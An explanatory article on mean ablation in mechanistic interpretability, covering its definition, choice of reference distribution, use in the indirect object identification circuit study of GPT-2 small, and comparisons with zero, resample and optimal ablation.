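# Mean ablation in mechanistic interpretability

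## What is mean ablation, and what does it remove?

Mean ablation is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher averages the output of one part of a network over a set of inputs, then runs the network with that part's output fixed at the average. If the network does its task just as well, that is evidence that the task did not depend on how the part's output varies between inputs. If performance collapses, the task probably did depend on that variation. The technique is most common in work on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The main difficulty is choosing which inputs to average over.

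### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure performance on a narrow task with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", this could be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a city name should come next, cancels out.

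Between the tokens and the logits, the model carries one vector for each token position, the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer then reads the stream and adds its results back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is made up of simple units called neurons and processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 such components. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a particular input.

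Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can swap one term and leave the others alone. The same structure lets us draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers can test whether a component has a causal role in the behaviour by ablating it, which means disabling it and seeing what changes. Observing activations alone can't establish this, because a head may respond reliably to names even though no later component uses its output.

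*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an experimenter who disables a component has to write something in its place. Wang and colleagues used the component's mean output rather than the more obvious choice, zero. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias term, a constant that is present whatever the input. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice.

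### Definition

Write a(x) for a component's activation on input x, and D for the reference distribution, the set of inputs that supplies the average. Then

μ = E[a(X′)], with X′ drawn from D,

and mean ablation runs the model on x with μ in place of a(x). The activation is usually a vector, in which case the average runs over each coordinate separately. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give this formula for the case where D is the task under study, and they class the method as a "total" ablation: the replacement is independent of x, so it cannot carry any information about x.

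To see what the swap takes away, it helps to split the activation in two, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, do:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the part common to the reference inputs and δ(x) is the deviation on this particular input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation subtracts only δ(x) from the residual stream. Since δ averages to zero over D by construction, the stream keeps its average value at the point where the component writes to it.

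How much this matters depends on the size of μ. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. If the mean is 101, mean ablation changes the activation by at most 1. Zero ablation changes it by at least 100, which may break the model on every task, even those unrelated to the component.

If μ is close to zero, however, mean ablation and zero ablation are nearly the same operation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them in several language models by disabling the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical judgement, once with zeros and once with a mean taken from grammatical sentences. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are around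 a ten-thousandth or less. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero. The choice of method therefore matters most in GPT-2, the model family that much of the circuit literature uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a head outputs a single number, a, which is 5, 7, 5 and 7 on four reference inputs. The mean is 6. A later unit computes max(0, a − 4), which is 1 when a is 5 and 3 when a is 7.

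| Head's output a | Unit, intact model | Unit, zero ablation | Unit, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

On an input where a = 7, the unit outputs max(0, 7 − 4) = 3. Zero ablation replaces a with 0, so the output falls to max(0, 0 − 4) = 0. Mean ablation replaces a with its mean, 6, so the output falls to 2. This drop of 1 equals the head's deviation from its mean on this input.

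The unit's threshold accounts for the head's average output of 6, so only the difference between 5 and 7 carries information about the input. Mean ablation removes that difference while keeping the unit in its working range. Zero ablation also removes the constant 6, without which the unit never fires, so someone who saw only the zero-ablation column might conclude that the head supplies all of the unit's signal. That is true in a sense, but it is a different finding from the head carrying information about which input is present.

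The average of the unit's intact outputs equals its output at the average, 2, because the unit is linear between 5 and 7. Li and Janson give the general version. The mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared distance from the real activation. If the rest of the model responds linearly to the component, with a slope that does not depend on the component's value, the mean is also the constant that changes the output least, again in squared distance. Most networks are far from linear, and in them the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute. Li and Janson therefore argue for optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that keeps the model closest to its original behaviour.

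### The reference distribution decides what counts as removed

Both μ and δ(x) depend on D as well as on the component. Nanda's glossary gives the training distribution as the normal choice of D, which for a language model means something like general web text. Circuit studies usually average over the prompts of one task, or over modified versions of those prompts.

Suppose every prompt in a task is Python code. A component then makes the same Python-related contribution on every prompt, so that contribution is part of μ and survives ablation. If μ is instead averaged over general web text, of which Python is a small share, most of that contribution falls into δ(x), and ablation removes it along with everything else that distinguishes these prompts from ordinary text. A circuit therefore has to include the components that recognise Python to pass a test that uses the web-text mean, but it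 can leave them out if the test uses the task's own mean.

The toy head also shows this. Suppose it outputs 5 or 7 on the task's prompts but about 1 on ordinary text, so the web-text mean is roughly 1. On the input where a = 7, ablating with the web-text mean gives max(0, 1 − 4) = 0, the same result as zero ablation. Ablating with the mean over the task's prompts gives 2, even though the head, input and unit are the same.

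Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a head that outputs a different name on each reference prompt. Mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but preserves the information that it is a name. Averaging over a narrow reference distribution can therefore leave too much information in place, because a clue that the model needs for the task may be constant across the task's prompts. To avoid this, they averaged over altered prompts that lack the clue. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise uses the average over corrupted versions of the task's inputs.

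Mean ablation depends on having prompts that resemble one another. Park and colleagues, who studied heads that emerge when a model is trained to reason, could not build a convincing reference set for open-ended mathematics problems because these vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. In a pilot on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they mean-ablated five heads that they had linked to reasoning, and the score on a set of competition problems fell from about 60 to about 50. Mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit produced the same drop, so the test did not distinguish the two groups. They returned to zero ablation, but cautioned that a large drop shows only that the model needs the heads when their output is removed entirely.

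### How to compute it

For a language model the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the reference inputs. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples of the task.
2. Run the intact model on each of them and store (in the jargon, cache) the component's activation at every token position.
3. Average over the inputs, separately at each position j, to get μ(j).
4. Start a run on a test input, and when the model reaches the component, overwrite its activation at each position j with μ(j).
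5. Let the rest of the run proceed. Earlier components are unaffected, and later ones compute as usual from the altered stream.
6. Compare a metric with its value in the intact run, averaged over many test inputs. The metric may be the logit difference, or a measure of how far the whole distribution of predictions has moved.

For a circuit, the experimenter does the same to every component outside it at once.

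Step 3 averages separately at each position, but the mean can also be taken across positions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes both options for an image model. Averaging over images alone removes what depends on the image but keeps a fixed profile across positions, while averaging over both images and positions removes that profile too. Practice also varies in language models, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages over all token positions in 96 prompts. The more the average pools, the less it preserves, so two experiments that both report "mean ablation" of the same head may have removed different things.

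Per-position averages preserve more, but they are less reliable at late positions when prompts differ in length. If a reference set has prompts of 14 to 19 tokens and only one reaches 19, the average at position 19 is that prompt's own activation. That average identifies the prompt, and the ablation changes nothing at that position when applied to it. Positions 17 and 18 have a milder version of this problem because few prompts contribute to them.

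Li and Janson had this problem in one of their datasets and fixed it by pooling the late positions. They take the length m of the shortest prompt, here 14. Each position before m keeps its own mean. They average all activations from position m onwards, across all prompts, into a single mean and use it at each of those positions. The late values then no longer identify a particular prompt. However, positions 15 and 18 now get the same replacement, so the ablation also removes any average difference between them.

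In Li and Janson's experiments, mean ablation leaves the first position unchanged without any special rule. Their prompts all begin with the same padding token, and information in these models flows only forwards, so every component has the same activation there on every prompt, and its mean equals its actual value. Attention heads may attend to that token when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal, and Li and Janson treat it as part of the architecture. They had to exempt it by hand from zero ablation.

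### Where the method came from

Researchers first used neutral averages to replace parts of a model's input. Li and Janson trace the idea to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how an image classifier's output changed. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered a dog's face. Li and Janson classify this method, which Zeiler and Fergus called occlusion, as mean ablation.

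By 2018 researchers were using mean ablation inside the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that clamping units of image classifiers to their mean activation hurt performance more than clamping them to zero, and chose zero for all their experiments. The bias argument would predict the opposite. The result is likely because their networks used rectified units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For such a unit, zero is an ordinary output that indicates it has detected nothing, while the mean can be a weak constant signal that the unit seldom produces. Zero is a more arbitrary choice for a transformer head.

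In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) removed a filter from an image network by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images. They reasoned that this stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the average signal leaving the layer. They called this "zeroing out", although the output is set to its mean rather than to zero. Removing the 10 most important of the 17,216 filters in the Inception-v3 classifier reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

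Wang and colleagues compare their mean ablation to a "bias correction method" in Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), which reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition. The name fits the toy example above, where the correction restores the constant that zero ablation would remove.

In the glossary, Nanda calls zero ablation the standard way to delete an activation but "arguably unprincipled" because of the bias problem, and writes that using the mean addresses this only imperfectly. His counterexample is an activation that always lies on a circle. The mean of the points is the centre, a value that the component never outputs, and later layers may not process it sensibly. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite activations, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call mean ablation "slightly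 more principled" than zero ablation. Their only stated reason is that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and for most purposes they instead recommend taking the replacement from a run on a second, carefully altered prompt.

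## How did the indirect object identification study use it?

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test an account of how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John, whose name appears twice, is the subject.

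The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling the gaps with random first names, places and objects. Each template has two versions, which differ in the order of the names in the opening clause. They call this distribution of prompts p_IOI. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The model gave the correct name the higher probability of the two on 99.3% of prompts, but the correct name's probability averaged only 49% because the sentence can also continue with words that are not names.

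A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads and four induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on two previous token heads, which record at each token what came just before it. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move the result to the end of the prompt, where it shifts the attention of three name mover heads from "John" to "Mary", which they copy to the output. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The other eight are backup name movers, which the team found only by ablating the regular ones.

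### Which prompts to average over

After rejecting zero as an arbitrary and noisy replacement, the team had to choose a reference distribution. In an early version of the experiments, they averaged over the task's own prompts, p_IOI, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads had little effect. These heads detect repeated names, and every prompt in p_IOI contains one. A duplicate token head's average over p_IOI therefore still indicated that some name had occurred twice, though not which one, so the ablation had failed to switch the heads off.

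A further experiment shows how much such a mean can leave in place. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first stood. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which they had altered one signal or both, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The position signal is the larger of the two. Within one template and one order of names, the repeated name first appears in the same place in every prompt, so a mean over those prompts would preserve the position signal.

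The researchers averaged activations over a distribution they call p_ABC, which uses the same templates but fills them with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The sentence still needs a name at the end, but no name is repeated and there is no single right answer.

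| Information in a head's output | Mean over p_IOI | Mean over p_ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the sentence | kept | kept |
| A name is due next | kept | kept |
| Some name has occurred twice | kept | removed |
| Where the repeated name first stood (fixed name order) | kept | removed |
| Which names are in the prompt | removed | removed |

The p_ABC mean still carries information about repetition. All p_ABC prompts have three different names, so a head that detects duplicates will output its usual "no duplicate" value on them, and the ablated model receives that value.

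Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each token position in each template, because the same position plays different grammatical roles in different templates. The tenth token, counting the comma, is the second "John" in "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave…" but "the" in "After the lunch, John and Mary went to the store". Averaging over both would blend a head's response to a name with its response to an article, and ablation would then damage information about the sentence's structure as well as about the names. They also chose only names, places and objects that are one token long, so all prompts from a template line up token by token. This avoids having too few examples to average at late positions.

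### Scoring the circuit

To run a circuit C on a prompt, Wang and colleagues mean-ablate every attention head outside C. They treat each head at each token position as a separate unit, so they leave a name mover active at the final token, where the circuit uses it, and ablate it everywhere else. The circuit contains 1.1% of these head-position pairs. F(C) is the resulting logit difference, averaged over p_IOI, and F(M) is the same quantity for the full model M.

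The study's first test is faithfulness, measured by the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the average scores of the full model and the circuit, where a smaller gap is better. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. Because the test compares averages, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still score well.

Wang and colleagues built a "naïve" circuit with about half as many heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and a few of the less clear-cut induction and duplicate token heads. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would favour the less complete explanation. Removing just the two negative heads from the full circuit raised the logit difference to 4.07, above that of the intact model. The naïve circuit omits those heads along with others that help, and the effects of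 the two omissions probably roughly cancel.

Completeness is meant to catch this. Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms for a task and either is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but if an experimenter ablates that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore require the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

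to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gaps were small for sets they picked at random and for whole classes of heads, and on these same tests the naïve circuit did visibly worse. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, each time choosing a head that did a lot of damage. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the team could not interpret the pattern. Under this search the full circuit did about as badly as the naïve one, so its advantage holds only for the easier tests.

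The third criterion, minimality, is that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, the experimenters look for some set K such that ablating the head on top of K changes the circuit's score. With the other two duplicate token heads already ablated, ablating head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For two of the backup heads, the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41, which is about 1% of the full model's score and the smallest change for any head. The test is easy to pass because the experimenters may choose whichever K gives the largest change for each head.

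Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction without ablating anything. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it choose wrongly more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result supports the claim about repetition and doesn't depend on the choice of mean.

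### The backup name movers

To check for missed heads, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The team labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the rest attend partly or mainly to the subject. After the ablation, the negative heads opposed the right answer less strongly, and one began to support it.

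*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a different sample of prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

A small effect under ablation therefore does not show that a component is unused. The name movers supply much of the answer in the intact model, but the 5% drop alone would suggest that they hardly matter. Ablating a backup while the name movers are working may also change very little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head if the researcher examines components one at a time in the intact model. Ablating heads in groups helps, but the researcher has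 to know which groups to try.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

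The effect also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on general text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found such compensation for many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

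Some of this compensation happens without any change in the other heads. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that mean ablation had this effect on 98.75% of the tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. They estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair.

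*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the backup heads' behaviour to the model's weights. In the intact model, the name movers' output stops the backup heads from attending to the indirect object, and ablating the name movers removes this effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar but broader claim in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They reduced a signal in stages rather than deleting it all at once, and measured what later components contributed at each stage. A true emergency backup would stay at its resting level and then switch on. In the IOI circuit, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach changed linearly instead, and all seven heads already opposed the signal in the intact model. On this account, "backup" is a misleading name for most of these heads, because ablation releases opposition that was already there. The other three heads do not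 fit the pattern, so the account may not cover every case.

### What the score leaves out

Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit with a method they call path patching, rather than with mean ablation. Path patching starts from a p_IOI prompt and a matching p_ABC prompt, which is the same sentence with three random names. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced one head's activation with its value on the second. To let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the logits or the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends), they held the other heads along the way at their original values. They averaged the effect over more than 200 such pairs to measure the importance of that route.

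The search used activations from individual prompts and followed particular routes, while the score used averages and altered what every later component read. The 87% supports the choice of heads and positions more than the arrows in the circuit diagram, because any head in the circuit can still read from any earlier one, whether or not the diagram connects them. Miller and colleagues point out this mismatch, and their re-tests of the circuit under other settings gave noticeably different scores.

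The main tests also left all 12 MLP layers running, so the circuit that recovered 87% consists of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues found that mean-ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so that the model preferred "John". Ablating any one of the other eleven made little difference, but ablating all eleven together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, a pattern also seen with the name movers. Wang and colleagues do not explain what these layers contribute.

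The team studied GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than the leading models when the study appeared in 2022. The study covers one sentence pattern, which the team chose partly because a simple algorithm solves it. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

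## How does it compare with zero and resample ablation, and when does the average mislead?

An ablation replaces a component's output with a value the component would not have produced on that input. If performance then drops, the network may have lost information it needed, or the new value may have put it in a state that never arises on real inputs, where training does not constrain its behaviour. Researchers call this second problem distribution shift. Zero, mean and resample ablation can all cause it, in different ways.

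### How each replacement leaves the distribution

A component may never output zero. McGrath and colleagues consider zero ablation typically out of distribution unless the network was trained with whole layers randomly dropped. The mean is usually closer to the real activations, but it may not match any of them.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, so every replacement is a value the component actually produces. McGrath and colleagues therefore call it "probably the most principled" of the methods they compare. It also preserves peculiarities that averaging can lose, such as the outlier values that emerge in large language models.

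However, the resampled activation may conflict with the original input, which the rest of the network is still processing. One IOI prompt might begin "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone at the store" and another "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". If one head's activations come from the second prompt and the rest from the first, later components receive names and grammatical cues that don't fit together. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on a task whose prompts all share one template, but much more on IOI, where two random prompts can differ at nearly every token.

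The methods also differ in how far they move the activation. With a = μ + δ as before, and test inputs drawn from the reference distribution, the expected squared distance between the original activation and its replacement is

- E‖δ‖² for mean ablation
- 2E‖δ‖² for resample ablation
- ‖μ‖² + E‖δ‖² for zero ablation

For the toy head that outputs 5 or 7 equally often, the average squared distance between the original output and its replacement is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resample ablation and 37 for zero ablation. Resampling doubles the squared distance of mean ablation because the original and the replacement vary independently around the mean. It therefore moves the residual stream about √2 times as far as mean ablation, and some of the extra damage it causes may come from the larger shift alone.

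### Averaging activations or averaging effects

Mean ablation may look like a cheap shortcut for resampling many times, but McGrath and colleagues stress that the two are quite different. Write f(x, a) for the result of running the model on x with the component's activation set to a. Then

mean ablation gives f(x, E[a(X′)])

resample ablation gives E[f(x, a(X′))]

Mean ablation runs the model once on the average activation, while resample ablation runs it on many real activations and averages the effects. The results are equal if the effect is linear in the activation, but otherwise they can differ widely.

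Resampling also takes more computation, because a single draw is noisy and several must be averaged. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 alternative prompts for each test prompt. On average, the ablated layer's direct contribution to the top answer fell to about zero, as it should, but the effect varied substantially between draws.

### An example where the mean misleads

Mean ablation can make an irrelevant component look essential. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 equally often, and the next step squares it. The output is 1 in both cases, so the activation's sign doesn't matter. But the mean activation is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0 on every input. Resample ablation replaces the activation with a value from another input, which is also +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1 and the test correctly shows no effect.

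The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing claims about networks by resampling activations, describes how such errors can distort a performance score. In a network that predicts a number, a module may be irrelevant on the data in question. If the module's mean activation happens to raise the prediction, mean ablation will seem to hurt performance where the prediction was already too high and improve it where the prediction was too low.

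The appendix also shows how mean ablation can hide a component that matters. In its example, a network trained with dropout has learned to use module M2 normally and to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean is zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the fallback, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resample ablation does not trigger it, so performance drops. The appendix describes this example as somewhat unrealistic.

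### An example where resampling misleads

Li and Janson describe a classifier with only two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels. It relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart, and outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would answer (0.5, 0.5). The loss, measured as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's activation from x′ while the model runs on x does more than remove the information about which input is present, because it supplies false information. The model then gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

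Whether mean ablation does better depends on how the rest of the model uses the component's activation. Suppose the activation a is +1 on input x and −1 on input x′, and the two logits are 5a and −5a. The model then gives the correct label a probability of 99.995%. If both inputs are equally common, the mean activation is 0, so mean ablation makes both logits 0 and gives each label a probability of 0.5. This removes the information about the input and gives a loss of about 0.69. Inserting the other input's activation gives a loss of about 10. Random resampling does this half the time, so its average loss is about 5, roughly seven times the loss from mean ablation.

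The intact logit difference is 10. Resampling gives +10 or −10, which average to 0, and mean ablation also gives 0. The two methods agree on the average logit difference because the logit difference is linear in the activation. They disagree on the loss because it penalises confident errors.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson use this example to separate two sources of damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later computation needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information. The misleading information can make the model behave as if it had a different input, as in the classifier, or it can conflict with what the other components carry and produce behaviour that no training input caused.

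A measure of importance should capture only the effect of deletion. In the squaring example, deletion does no damage because no later step uses the sign, so all the damage from mean ablation comes from spoofing. Zero, mean and random resample ablation all delete all the information the component carries about the input, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing.

A short calculation shows why the mean is the best constant for a linear model. Suppose the model's output is M·a + b, where M and b may vary with the input but M is independent of a, and the loss is the squared distance from the original output. Replacing a with a constant c then costs E‖M(c − a)‖². Writing c − a as (c − μ) + (μ − a) splits the cost in two:

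E‖M(c − a)‖² = E‖M(c − μ)‖² + E‖M(μ − a)‖²

The cross term vanishes because μ − a averages to zero and is independent of M. The last term doesn't depend on c, and the one before it is zero when c = μ, so no constant does better than the mean.

Squaring violates the linearity assumption. The result can also fail under a different loss, even when the logits are linear. In the two-input classifier, suppose x occurs 90% of the time. The mean activation is then 0.8, and the ablated model gives x's label a probability of 99.97%, far above x's 90% frequency. Its average loss is about 0.8. A constant of about 0.22 would instead give the prediction (0.9, 0.1), which matches the input frequencies, and reduce the loss to 0.32.

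### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose searching for that constant directly. Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with

a* = the constant a that minimises E[loss(model run on X with the component set to a, intact model run on X)]

There is no formula for the best constant, a*, so the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. The best constant gives the right answer in both examples. On the squared activation it is +1 or −1, which leaves the output unchanged. On the classifier with equally common inputs it is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69.

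Li and Janson also prove that no replacement independent of the input can do less damage than a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss. If a method draws its replacement without regard to the input, its expected loss is the average of the expected losses for the values it draws, and that average can't be lower than the minimum. This covers zero and mean ablation, which always use the same value, as well as random resampling. Since a* carries no information about the input either, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what a* causes to spoofing.

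One comparison of the methods on IOI ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP layers separately. The reference method was paired counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with the one from the same sentence with random names. Because the two sentences match at almost every token, conflicts are less likely, but the replacement still carries some information about the original prompt.

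| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over random-name prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
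| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If Li and Janson are right about the excess, at least two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation shows for a typical component is spoofing. That share is higher for the components that mean ablation ranks as most important. Averaged over all 156 components, optimal ablation does about 9% as much damage as mean ablation, well below the median ratio of 33%, so the ratio must be lower where the damage is large.

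Mean and resample ablation ranked components about equally well, and zero ablation did clearly worse. Averaging over random-name prompts instead of IOI prompts made almost no difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the IOI mean failed to switch off the duplicate token heads, because a correlation over 156 components can easily stay high when a few of them change a lot. The reference for these comparisons is the earlier method that Li and Janson consider least prone to spoofing, not a ground truth about importance.

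Optimal ablation still causes some spoofing if every possible value of a component strongly suggests a particular input, because no constant is then neutral. The search may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the intact model doesn't use for the task, which makes the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms because they would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a reason to be less confident about that.

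### Is any internal intervention in distribution?

All of these methods are open to the objection that they create combinations of activations that practically never occur on real inputs. A neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone creates such a combination even if the new value is common in itself. If any departure from the distribution of real activations invalidates an experiment, nearly all ablations are invalid.

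Li and Janson accept the premise, but they argue that the right criterion is whether the replacement conveys something false to the later layers, not whether it is out of distribution. Testing for the latter is too strict because a combination that never occurs is harmless if later computation handles it just like the original. It is also too lenient because a replacement can keep the network within its usual range of states and still mislead it, as when the classifier receives the activation from the other input.

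This criterion seems right to me, but it is hard to apply because an experimenter can't directly observe what a value represents to later layers. Optimal ablation offers only an indirect check. If some constant does much less damage than the mean, replacing the activation with the mean did more than delete information.

Training the network to recognise a neutral value would be more direct. After training with dropout, for example, zero can signal that a component is missing. Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study, and that dropout encourages redundancy, which makes the network harder to interpret.

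### Results from other models

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation with "peak" ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. They tested two text generators (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), a model that fills in masked words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT), ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until all were ablated. They expected damage to come from both lost information and added noise, a distinction much like that between deletion and spoofing.

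No method did the least damage in every model. Ablating half of Mistral's attention neurons reduced its next-token accuracy from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean, 48% with zero, and between 18% and 27% with resampling. In ViT, zero and mean tied at 48.6%, slightly ahead of peak, though the differences were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, zero preserved the most accuracy, but resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

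The constants did similarly well because most of the neurons have roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, so the mean, the peak and zero nearly coincide. A minority have two peaks, neither at zero, and their mean can fall in the gap between the peaks, as in the squaring example. Ablating to the peak avoids that error but would fail on the two-input classifier, because it would replace both inputs' activations with the activation of one.

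Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels. Circuit researchers take them from other prompts of the same task, so the poor results for resampling are weak evidence about the method as they use it.

Park and colleagues chose zero ablation after mean ablation barely separated their reasoning heads from others, though they agree that the mean is often preferable in controlled settings such as IOI. A method that separates two groups more sharply is not necessarily more accurate. On two sets of competition problems, zeroing the reasoning heads in their 1.5-billion-parameter model did more damage than zeroing the base model's heads, but on two other benchmarks it did less. Zeroing a group of heads from a trivia circuit reduced all four scores to 0. Zero ablation alone can't show whether those heads are essential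 to everything the model does or the zeros broke the model in a way that has little to do with what the heads compute.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia tested for this kind of breakage. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information between positions in a different way. Mean ablation of a block adds the vector μ − a to the residual stream. For each block, the researchers also added the same vector with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it bears no relation to what the block computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage reflects how sensitive the network is at that point, rather than the information the ablation removed.

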